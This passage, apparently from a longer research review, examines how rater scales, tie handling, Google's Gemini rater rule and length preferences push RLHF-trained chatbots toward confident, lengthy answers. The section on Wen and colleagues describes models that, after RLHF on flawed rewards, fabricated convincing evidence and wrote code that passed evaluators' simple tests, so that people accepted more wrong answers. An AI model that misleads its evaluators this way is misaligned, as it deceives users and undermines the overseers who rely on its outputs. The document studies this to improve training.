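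| Forced choice, 60% pick the plain answer | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.41 | 2% |
| Marked as ties, then dropped | 12 | 8 | 0 | 0.41 | 2% |
| Marked as ties and kept | 12 | 8 | 80 | 0.09 | 29% |

The gaps in the first three rows follow from the Bradley-Terry formula, and the last row uses a version of it that allows ties. For the final column, the ideal solution of the usual RLHF objective multiplies the model's original odds by a factor that depends on the reward gap $\Delta r$:

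$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\Delta r/\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. The table uses 0.1, as do some of the experiments in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024). At that setting, a gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of a plain answer by about 58. Real training usually stops short of the ideal solution, and a larger $\beta$ weakens the effect. With $\beta$ at 0.7, the same gap would multiply the odds by only 1.8.

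Giving raters a tie button and then dropping the ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, produces the same gap as a forced choice in which undecided raters lean toward the plain answer. Dropping ties leaves only the 20 raters with a preference, who favor the plain answer 12 to 8. To reduce the gap, developers must also use the ties in training.

### Training on ties

In 1967, the statisticians Rao and Kupper assumed that a judge declares a tie when the difference between two items is too small to notice. In their version of the formula, the probability that answer A wins is

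$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta e^{r_B}}$$

The probability that B wins has the same form, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. At $\theta = 1$, ties never happen and the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. At $\theta = 3$, the value used for the table's last row, two equally good answers tie half the time.

Liu and colleagues used this formula to work out what goes wrong when raters who see a tie have to choose and do so at random. If $\Delta r$ is the true gap between two answers, a reward model fitted with the ordinary formula learns

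$$\Delta \hat{r} = \Delta r + \log \frac{2\theta + (1+\theta^2)e^{-\Delta r}}{1+\theta^2 + 2\theta e^{-\Delta r}}$$

The added term always pulls the gap toward zero. With $\theta = 3$, it shrinks a true gap of 1 to 0.77. Random choices can weaken a sound preference, such as one for "I don't know" over a date the rater has found to be false, but they can't create a penalty for hedging.

Human datasets with ties are scarce, so Liu and colleagues had open-weight language models label the ties. Fine-tuning with the tie formula then worked significantly better than with the ordinary one.

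Chen and colleagues tested ties in translation and summarization using direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. For translation, they created ties by pairing outputs that an automatic quality measure scored nearly the same. Adding those pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better output labeled as the winner, made the results worse. This fits the common practice of discarding such pairs, as Llama 3's developers did. When Chen and colleagues labeled the pairs as ties and used a formula that allows them, performance didn't suffer. A tie label pushes the gap between two outputs toward zero, which also keeps the model closer to its starting point.

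Neither paper used ties marked by human raters or measured how often the trained models hedged. They show that developers can use tie labels, but not that doing so would make a chatbot express doubt more often.

### Hedges in preference data

The main early evidence that preference data penalizes doubt comes from Zhou and colleagues. They gave a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, questions about capital cities followed by openings such as "I think it's", taken from language models' answers. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

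Zhou and colleagues then searched four datasets used to train that reward model, including Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones. Emphatic wording was also slightly more common in rejected texts, at 2.95% compared with 2.72%. Raters thus seem to have preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatic ones.

The reward model's penalty for hedging is much larger than these figures imply. If a hedge appears in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, about 47% of the texts with hedges were chosen. A split of 47 to 53 corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.1, but the gap between the plain and hedged openings was 5.89. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of that size means that more than 99% of raters would prefer the plain opening.

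Part of the difference may come from the test itself, because the reward model was trained on complete replies but scored only the openings of answers. The counts also include hedges of every kind, even those in long texts where one "perhaps" hardly matters. One of the four datasets is labeled synthetic, so it may not reflect human judgments at all. Although the −1.86 is good evidence of how this reward model treats hedges, it is therefore a poor estimate of how much people dislike them.

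Zhou and colleagues also asked several generations of models to answer multiple-choice questions and express their certainty. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 used more hedges than emphatic phrases, but the pattern reversed after RLHF. Llama 2's pretrained and chat versions differed in the same way. This suggests that the change comes from a late stage of training, but doesn't show that the ratings in particular caused it. Across nine chat models, 47% of the answers with emphatic wording were wrong.

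Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for raters' preferences without deciding in advance which ones to test. They used a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that broke down the difference between two replies into a few recognizable features. They then estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred over another of the same length.

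| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions, not neutrality | −8 |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on the user's circumstances | +1 |

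Raters' preferences thus depend on the setting. In PRISM, where many conversations concern politics or religion, raters were less likely to choose a reply that gave a definitive opinion or one that declined to give an opinion. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results offer little evidence about how raters treat "I don't know" in reply to a question about a date. The feature in Anthropic's data combines uncertainty with deflection, and raters may have disliked the deflection more than the uncertainty.

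### Assertive answers and missed errors

Raters may also reward confidence because it makes mistakes harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers scored the quality of each reply from 1 to 5, and another group checked the same replies for errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other fault. Factual errors lowered it much less, perhaps because they are harder to spot. Crowdworkers agreed far more about whether a reply was a refusal than about whether it was factually correct.

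In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or cautious and uncertain. They checked some of the replies themselves and compared their findings with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers missed factual errors, especially in the assertive replies. They also thought the cautious replies contained more errors than replies written without a special tone, when in fact they contained fewer. The cautious replies tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

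A rater who can't check the library's opening date may therefore judge "It opened in 1911" more accurate than "I think it opened in 1911," and prefer it even under a guideline that puts truth first. Quality scores rose with assertiveness (correlation 0.68), but Hosking and colleagues caution that either could cause the other. They left refusals out of the error comparison because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

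Hosking and colleagues also found that the chat version of Llama 2, trained with RLHF on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models at the same quality score. They call this preliminary evidence. The models also differed in their developers and training data, so RLHF may not explain the difference.

### Reward models and stated confidence

A rater's preferences affect a chatbot only if the reward model learns them and passes them on. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this step by changing the reward model and then using it to train language models. They used explicit confidence scores from 0 to 10, which are easier to control than hedges.

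Leng and colleagues began with RewardBench, a test in which each prompt comes with a better and a worse reply. ArmoRM, a widely available reward model, rated the better reply higher in 92% of the pairs. When they added a low confidence score to every better reply and a high one to every worse reply, that figure fell to 41%. When they gave ArmoRM two copies of the same bad reply with different confidence scores, it rated the more confident copy higher 87% of the time.

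To correct this, they made two copies of each reply in a set of training comparisons, one with a high confidence score and one with a low score. They then trained a reward model to prefer the confident copy of a chosen reply and the unconfident copy of a rejected one. After this training, the share of rejected replies for which the model preferred the confident copy fell from 94% to 38%, but the share for chosen replies also fell, from 97% to 64%.

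The table shows results for Llama 3 8B after training with each reward model, when asked to state its confidence in its answers. A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better.

| Training | CommonsenseQA: ECE | CommonsenseQA: accuracy | TruthfulQA: ECE | TruthfulQA: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.208 | 71.8% | 0.461 | 41.1% |
| Ordinary RLHF | 0.173 | 76.4% | 0.425 | 46.5% |
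| RLHF with confidence prompts, original reward model | 0.222 | 77.5% | 0.548 | 44.1% |
| RLHF with confidence prompts, corrected reward model | 0.121 | 77.1% | 0.399 | 47.0% |

The last two rows use the same prompts and differ only in the reward model. Correcting the reward model reduced calibration error on both tests and left accuracy about the same or slightly higher. This is direct evidence that a reward model that scores confident answers higher can make a language model overstate its confidence.

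Leng and colleagues also say that ordinary RLHF worsens calibration, but their results on this point are mixed. Across 24 comparisons, covering two models, six tests and two ways of prompting, ordinary RLHF raised the calibration error in 11 and lowered it in 13. Accuracy rose in all 13 cases where the error fell. A model that keeps expressing the same high confidence becomes better calibrated if it is right more often.

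The correction required no new human ratings, and the original comparisons still had only winners and losers, so developers can reduce overconfidence without giving raters a tie option. The experiments don't show whether the corrected models would hedge more in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for a number.

### GPT-4's probabilities

OpenAI's charts show that GPT-4's internal probabilities became less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, but they don't measure the confidence expressed in its wording. Leng and colleagues mention sharper probabilities as a possible cause of overconfidence after RLHF, and the odds formula above shows how probabilities can become sharper.

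If a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.3 on a set of questions, and A is right in 70% of cases, its probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If the reward model scores A slightly higher each time, RLHF raises the odds of A. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward gap of 0.23 multiplies the odds by ten, which raises the probability of A from 0.7 to 0.96. A is still right only 70% of the time, so the model has become overconfident.

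This can happen even if no rater dislikes hedging. Accurate ratings that included every tie raters saw would still give some answers higher rewards than others. The GPT-4 charts are consistent with ratings biased against doubt, but they are not evidence of that bias.

### Newer reward models

Developers have since trained reward models on more carefully selected data, but the bias has persisted. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time and the older OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had studied. This time the researchers gave the reward models complete answers, adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some and leaving the others direct.

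They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possible answers in this order:

1. right and direct
2. right and hedged
3. wrong and hedged
4. wrong and direct

All five reward models instead preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Their accuracy also fell by 22.6% on average when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't. A chatbot trained with such a reward model could receive a higher reward for a confident wrong answer than for a correct one that was appropriately hedged.

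Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias without retraining. Much as Son and colleagues did for refusals, they found a direction for hedging by comparing each reward model's internal activity on hedged and direct versions of the same answers. They then subtracted the part of the activity that lay along this direction before the reward model calculated its score. With $h$ for the activity and $p$ for the direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected activity is

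$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

After the correction, the reward models gave hedged answers more credit. They still scored direct answers higher where they could already distinguish the right answer from the wrong one, but scored hedged answers higher where they had picked the wrong answer. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

A similar correction for stated confidence worked less consistently. The researchers had each reward model choose a low, medium or high confidence label, and measured how strongly its choice correlated with whether it had identified the correct answer. At full strength, the correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, apparently by removing useful information along with the bias. A half-strength correction left the second model's correlation at 0.35.

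All of these tests used questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues did not measure how much of the bias a chatbot picks up during RLHF.

### Is the missing tie to blame?

None of these studies compared raters who could mark a tie with raters who could not. Several found that people disliked doubt even when they didn't have to pick a winner. Hosking and colleagues' raters scored replies from 1 to 5 and could give two replies the same score. Reddit users vote for comments they like and can ignore the rest. LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots, lets them declare a tie, yet a refusal lowered a reply's win rate there by 31 points. Raters can therefore be biased against doubt without a forced choice, though a forced choice could make the bias stronger.

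The evidence is better for what happens after the raters have chosen. In a side result, *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes a reward model trained on comparisons in which the preferred replies contained more hedges. The correlation between its preferences and the difference in hedging was 0.26, up from 0.07 in the original reward model. Hedging was not the only difference, because the preferred replies were also longer and often contained exclamation marks. Leng and colleagues' experiment connects the reward model to the confidence that a chatbot expresses, but no comparable experiment connects the rating scale to the raters' choices.

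Models may also learn confident wording before any rater compares their answers. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) finds that phrases expressing certainty or doubt vary between domains in training data, and argues that models will probably reproduce these patterns whether or not they are sure. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed GPT-4o equal numbers of confident and uncertain examples, then had it answer the same questions in five languages. In Japanese, 59% of its expressions of certainty or doubt were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% were emphatic. Both patterns match what linguists have documented about speakers of those languages. A missing tie option can't easily explain these patterns, unless OpenAI used different rating scales for different languages.

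Researchers could test the effect of the scale without training a model. They could show two groups of raters the same pairs of wrong answers, with one plain answer and one hedged answer in each pair. One group would use Lambert's eight-step scale, and the other would use the same scale with a ninth step in the middle for ties. If the missing midpoint matters, the first group should choose the plain answers more often than the second group would if its ties were split evenly.

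## Google's rule that Gemini raters should not skip prompts

Raters who can't mark a tie may still be able to skip the question. In December 2024, the technology site TechCrunch reported, citing internal guidance, that Google had largely stopped letting contractors skip prompts when rating answers from its Gemini models. Few bans on annotator abstention have become public in such explicit wording.

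The contractors worked for GlobalLogic, an outsourcing company owned by Hitachi. They assessed Gemini's answers for factors such as truthfulness, according to Techzine's *Google’s Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses*. Before Google's rule, a contractor with no scientific background could skip a niche question about cardiology.

Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes both versions of the rule. Google used to tell contractors who did "not have critical expertise (e.g. coding, math) to rate this prompt" to "please skip this task." The new version reads, "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Google told them to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked knowledge of the field. Android Authority quotes the same wording.

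Contractors could still skip a task, but only if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful content that they needed to sign special consent forms to evaluate. One contractor objected that they had thought the point of skipping was "to increase accuracy by giving it to someone ..."

The rule only restricts raters from skipping prompts. As published, it doesn't require them to mark Gemini down for saying "I don't know", so any effect on the model's confidence would have to come from how they rate answers they can't check.

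### Google's reply

After the article appeared, Google told Engadget in a statement that raters "perform a wide range of tasks across many different Google products and platforms" and give feedback on style, format and other factors as well as content. Google added that their ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but taken together are "a helpful data point" for measuring how well its systems work.

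A spokesperson added that the new wording wouldn't necessarily change Gemini's accuracy, because raters were to judge only the parts they understood. Someone without expertise in a subject can still report a formatting problem, for example. The spokesperson also pointed to FACTS Grounding, a benchmark released that week that tests whether answers are sufficiently detailed and accurate. But it checks accuracy against material supplied with the question, so it isn't designed to catch errors in Gemini's answers about cardiology when no such material is supplied.

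The argument about formatting is reasonable, since a skipped prompt yields no feedback. It is strongest if Google collects separate scores for format and content, because in a single overall score, raters' opinion of the format also counts toward the content.

The word "directly" leaves room for the ratings to influence training. RLHF passes ratings through a reward model, so a company could train on them and still describe their effect as indirect. Google Search uses ratings in a similar way. About 16,000 contractors score search results, and although no single score changes a page's position, the data help test and train the rankings (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines*).

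Google had also described ratings for Bard, Gemini's predecessor, as feedback "to improve these models" and said they "don't directly impact the output of our models." In a later statement quoted by Futurism, Google again said that ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms or models."

Some GlobalLogic raters did more than score answers. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) profiles Ricardo Levario, a former teacher who often rewrote AI responses and drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. A rewritten response can serve as a training demonstration. Even if Google used the raters' scores only for measurement, they could affect which version of Gemini it chose to release.

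### Three minutes to check an answer

Raters had complained about judging unfamiliar subjects long before the rule changed. *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, drew on six Google contract workers and internal documents. Raters assessed answers on subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise, with deadlines as short as three minutes. Their instructions included an example about evidence for the right dose of Lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

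Google asked Bard's raters to check that answers contained no inaccurate or misleading information, using only their "current knowledge or quick web search." For rating helpfulness, the guidelines added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." A sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988, which the guidelines called a minor error. That is reasonable for a film, but a rater with three minutes and no medical training may not be able to tell a minor error from a serious one in an answer about lisinopril.

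Google told Bloomberg that some workers who worried about accuracy may have been rating tone or presentation instead. The workers said they didn't know where the answers came from or where their feedback went.

Even when they could skip prompts, Gemini's raters did not always stick to subjects they knew. In The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google's AI bot*, published about six months before the change, GlobalLogic contractors described covering many subjects a day. One, Hayes Hightower Cooper, a former English teaching assistant, worked on a question about petri dishes for growing black mold. Cooper rated grammar, clarity and sensitivity, among other things, which supports Google's point that ratings cover more than facts.

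Another contractor, the anthropologist Mariangela Mihai, said that a team of four got through 12,000 prompts in four days. If they split the prompts among themselves and worked eight hours a day, they spent an average of about 38 seconds on each.

In September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union (2025) announced the results of a survey of 160 US data workers, conducted after the rule changed. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, 69% had to meet an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those felt it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally because of the time limits. One in five received tasks several times a day that they weren't adequately trained to do.

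The survey covered workers from 28 vendors, whom the organizers found through social media and worker networks, so its percentages don't describe Gemini's raters in particular. Skipping for lack of time also differs from skipping for lack of expertise. One worker with a doctorate said an employer had recruited specialists in biology and then given them the same work as everyone else. So even if a company employed "someone better", a skipped question might never have reached them.

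AWU-CWA and TechEquity describe the old Gemini rule as encouraging raters not to approve content outside their expertise. Their description doesn't distinguish withholding approval from skipping a prompt, and only withholding approval counts against an answer.

No reversal or other change to the 2024 rule has become public, and it is unclear whether the rule still applies. Later news coverage turned to layoffs. Goreja (2025) reported that more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products had lost their jobs, and Tom's Hardware reported that some had heard the reason was a "ramp-down" of their project.

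### Votes from raters who would have skipped

Suppose Gemini gives two answers to a specialist question. One is correct but hedged, and the other is wrong but sounds certain. Of 100 raters, 40 know the subject and choose the correct answer, so the result depends on the other 60.

| What the other 60 raters do | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the wrong answer | Right answer's share | Reward gap in favor of the right answer |
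|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip coins | 70 | 30 | 70% | 0.85 |
| Choose the confident answer | 40 | 60 | 40% | −0.41 |
| Skip | 40 | 0 | 100% | Grows until training stops |

The last column uses the Bradley-Terry formula, which has no finite best fit when every vote agrees. Random votes again add only noise, which shrinks the gap between the scores, but votes for the more confident-sounding answer add bias, and the reward model learns to rank the answers in the wrong order.

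The 60 raters don't all have to follow the tone for this to happen. Let $k$ be the share of raters who know the subject and $s$ the share of the others who choose the confident answer. The wrong answer receives $s(1-k)$ of the votes, so it wins when

$$s > \frac{1}{2(1-k)}$$

If 40% of raters know the subject ($k=0.4$), the confident wrong answer needs votes from more than 83% of the uninformed raters to win a majority. With $k=0.05$, which may be closer to the truth for a niche cardiology question, it needs only 53%. If half or more of the raters know the subject, it can't win a majority. The new rule therefore poses the greatest risk on obscure prompts, which raters were also most likely to skip under the old rule.

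More raters help against noise but not against bias. If nine randomly chosen raters judge the pair, the majority picks the right answer about 90% of the time when the uninformed raters guess at random, and about 27% of the time when they follow the tone. With 99 raters, these figures are nearly 100% and about 2%.

Confident answers are often right, and a rater who picks them for their tone then makes the right choice. The next table covers a set of comparisons in which the confident answer is right half the time. As before, 40% of raters know the subject.

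| What the other raters do | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the confident answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flip coins | 70% | 50% |
| Choose the confident answer | 70% | 80% |
| Skip | 100% | 50% |

The first two groups of raters are equally accurate, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see no difference between them. But a reward model trained on the second group's votes would learn to favor a confident tone. If it couldn't distinguish true answers from false ones, the 80-to-20 split would lead it to score confident answers 1.39 higher than less confident ones.

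Skipping also has a drawback, because it leaves 40 votes instead of 100. If each prompt goes to only one rater, six in ten of these prompts get no rating. A developer without experts to rate them could end up with very little data on specialist subjects, and would also lose the feedback on style and format that Google says it wants.

### Using the note

Under the new rule, the raters who would have skipped are supposed to note that they lack expertise. If all 60 do so, Google can drop their votes on accuracy and keep their ratings of the format. The reward model would then learn as much about accuracy as if they had skipped, and more about presentation, which would make the new rule better than the old one.

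Google could also give the noted votes less weight. If each counts as a quarter of a vote and all 60 of those raters choose the confident answer, the right answer wins 40 to 15, with 73% of the weighted vote. The right answer wins at any weight below two thirds.

Neither correction helps with raters who wrongly believe they know the subject. If 20 of the 60 leave no note and choose the confident answer, dropping the noted votes leaves 40 votes for the right answer and 20 for the wrong one. The old rule had the same weakness, since those 20 wouldn't have skipped. Raters who know they lack expertise might also leave out the note to save time when they face a deadline.

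The published accounts don't describe what Google does with the raters' notes. If Google ignores them, the votes count in full, and the instruction to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" may even encourage bias, because a non-expert may understand how clear and confident a cardiology answer sounds better than its medical content.

### RLHF and convincing errors

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) show how training on imperfect judgments can make a model's mistakes harder to spot. They trained small models with RLHF and asked people to judge answers from before and after the training.

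In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. That was too little time to read the passages carefully, since they averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests.

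Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading task, one trained on people's evaluations of similar arguments and the other on votes from LMArena. In the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, much as the students relied on a few simple tests of their own.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
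|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, LMArena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved of the models' answers more often, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase.

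After RLHF, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded correctness, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, not reinforcement learning in general.

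Evaluators could express doubt by marking 50% confidence, but the payment scheme gave them a reason to guess instead. In the programming task, "unsure" earned $2. Claiming full confidence earned $9 if the evaluator was right and $1 if not, so a random guess made with full confidence earned $5 on average. The scheme was the same before and after RLHF, so it doesn't explain why evaluators made more mistakes afterward.

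The time limits applied only to the people who judged the results. The evaluations behind the first reading reward came from people without a time limit, so the experiment doesn't show that hurried raters produce worse training data. Wen and colleagues also didn't vary the evaluators' expertise, let them skip, or measure hedging. Their models, based on Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, were much smaller than commercial chatbots.

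The results suggest how the problem could grow over repeated rounds of training. If a company trains a model on ratings and then asks equally hurried raters to judge the new version, they may accept more of its wrong answers than before. In the lost-skip example, the 60 uninformed raters would become more likely to vote for the confident error, and the company would train the next reward model on those votes.

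### Possible effects on Gemini

Google defended the new wording and, according to Engadget, did not dispute it, which is good evidence that the rule existed. Its effect on Gemini is unknown. Google hasn't published how often raters skipped prompts before the change. If they rarely did, the ban added few uninformed votes, and accounts from earlier in 2024 suggest that non-experts were already rating specialist answers. If they skipped often, the effect would depend on whether they then tended to vote for confident errors and whether Google trained on those votes without giving them less weight.

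Comparing Gemini models from before and after December 2024 wouldn't show whether the rule made them overconfident. Google previewed Gemini 2.0 that month, and each new version changes pretraining, data and reward methods, whose effects are hard to separate from any effect of the ratings. Gemini 4's low rate of guessing in tests by the firm Artificial Analysis in late 2026 doesn't show that the rule was harmless either, because later training could have corrected a bias that the ratings introduced.

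## Rules and preferences that favor longer answers

Rules that favor length put short replies such as "I don't know" at a disadvantage. They can also affect longer answers, in which a model can abstain silently by leaving out facts it isn't sure of. However, public guidelines warn against long answers more often than they require them.

OpenAI's evaluation instructions for InstructGPT listed "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as an example of helpful behavior. The demonstrations were also short, with a median of 18 tokens (roughly 14 words) for prompts written by contractors and 39 tokens for prompts from customers. Some of these tasks only called for a label such as "Positive."

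LAION's *Guidelines* told contributors to the OpenAssistant dataset to "keep replies concise" but include details that expand on the user's request. People who ranked replies were told not to judge them by length, and had to penalize replies that buried the requested information under superfluous details. They also had to rank an admission of ignorance above a false answer. Thousands of Databricks employees wrote the Dolly 15k dataset, and Databricks says they could not use generative AI or any website except Wikipedia.

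In *HelpSteer* (2023), NVIDIA had raters describe each reply's verbosity on a scale from 0 to 4, separately from its helpfulness and correctness. The *HelpSteer2* (2024) guidelines include an example in which the prompt asks for a yes or no answer. The reply "No" gets the top helpfulness score, and a full sentence with the same meaning gets one point less. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) still uses a descriptive scale for verbosity.

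A score meant to describe replies can later become a target for the model. The model in *HelpSteer* learned to write replies that matched requested scores, and the researchers normally requested the maximum for verbosity, helpfulness and correctness. Its replies averaged 1,193 characters, compared with 604 for a model trained without the scores. In *HelpSteer2*, by contrast, the researchers gave verbosity no weight when they ranked replies for one of their training methods.

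None of these rules sets a minimum length, and written length targets seem to be rare. Mercor, a company that supplies training data, comes closest in its *Example RLHF guidelines*. It asks annotators to write open-ended prompts "to encourage detailed responses" and to avoid questions that limit depth. Annotators then rank the answers by helpfulness first and accuracy second, the same order OpenAI used for InstructGPT's training data.

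### How extra length can force guesses

Suppose an annotator writing about the Marlow Creek library is 95% confident in each of five facts but needs fifteen more statements to meet a length target. The annotator can add claims they are only 60% confident in, or explain the first five facts, for example by saying what a lending library is. In the table, each explanatory statement is assumed to have a 99% chance of being right.

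| Answer | Statements | Expected to be right | Expected to be wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five facts | 5 | 4.75 | 0.25 | 95% |
| Five facts and fifteen uncertain ones | 20 | 13.75 | 6.25 | 69% |
| Five facts and fifteen explanatory statements | 20 | 19.60 | 0.40 | 98% |

The uncertain facts raise the expected number of errors from 0.25 to 6.25. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right falls from 77% to about 1 in 2,700. The explanatory statements add almost no errors, so a length target forces guessing only if the writer has to fill the space with new facts.

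The longer answer with uncertain facts also contains nine more true statements, which some readers may want. Under the first section's scoring rule, adding a fact held with 60% confidence raises the expected score whenever the penalty $L$ for an error is below 1.5.

Rules about completeness can create the same pressure as a length target. *HelpSteer* gives its top correctness score only to replies with "no necessary details missing." A reply that is "mostly wrong or incomplete" gets 1 point, and one that mixes correct and incorrect information gets 2. If a user asks for a full history of the library, a rater could therefore give the five-fact answer 1 point and the answer with about six errors 2 points. A bare "I don't know" might get 0, the score for not attempting the task.

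*HelpSteer2* kept this scale and added a checkbox for missing key information. But it also told raters to score a reply that declines to answer for lack of internet access above one that makes up facts.

### Length and accuracy in GPT-4o

In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer answers are less accurate. They asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, varying only the requested length. An automated checker split each answer into individual claims and looked for support on Wikipedia, then on Google. As length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% to 90.5% in the biographies and from 98.1% to 96.9% in the other descriptions.

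If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, about 10.5% of the claims in the extra 400 words of a biography were unsupported, far below the 40% error rate of the uncertain facts about the library. The 500-word biography would still contain between eight and nine times as many unsupported claims as the 100-word one.

Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for the decline. The first was that early errors lead to later ones. They changed a fact in the opening sentence of a biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o write the rest. The rest was 91.2% accurate after the false opening and 90.8% after the original, so early errors didn't lead to more errors later.

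The second hypothesis was that models become less accurate as the preceding text gets longer. GPT-4o wrote 200 words about each person's career after a passage on their early life. The career section was 92.5% accurate when the earlier passage had 100 words and 92.3% accurate when it had about 400.

The remaining explanation was that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. The researchers tested this by comparing 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Splitting the 400 words between early life and personal life raised accuracy from 82.5% to 85.4%, and other pairs of topics gave similar gains. The total length was the same, so the decline came mainly from having to say more about one topic.

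The checker agreed with human judgments on 89% of claims, so the exact accuracy figures are uncertain. Zhao and colleagues also didn't measure abstention, for example by letting GPT-4o stop early when it had nothing reliable to add.

In *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), hallucinated answers were longer than correct ones and varied more in length. Length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. A model may write more because it lacks a clear answer, so this doesn't show that length causes hallucinations. The paper also suggests that early errors lead to further errors, but the experiment with false opening sentences showed no such effect in GPT-4o.

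### How much of the reward came from length

If written rules rarely require long answers, the pressure toward length must come mostly from elsewhere, such as raters' preferences and what reward models learn from them. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured this pressure in LLaMA 7B, a small model by current standards, which they trained with RLHF on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of long answers, Stack uses upvotes from a technical question-and-answer site, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences.

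To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers from before and after RLHF by length, in 20-token bands, and compared rewards within each band. If RLHF had improved answers in other ways, rewards should have risen even among answers of similar length.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length. If an answer has $n$ tokens and the target is $T$, the reward is

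$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{n}{T} - 1\right|$$

With WebGPT's target of 156 tokens, a 156-token answer scores 1 and a 78-token answer scores 0.5, regardless of content. The win rates below measure how often OpenAI models, used in place of human raters, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the supervised model it started from.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after ordinary RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with reward model | Win rate with length formula |
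|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 to 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 to 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 to 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset with human comparisons, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Stack's figure may be higher partly because its answers were already close to the length limit before training, leaving little room to lengthen them.

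The length formula matched the reward model's win rates closely, but the judges weren't choosing answers on length alone. When Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the supervised model, the win rate was only 48% on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD. They suggest that the penalty for moving too far from the starting model kept RLHF from adding repetitive filler, so the model learned to write more descriptive answers.

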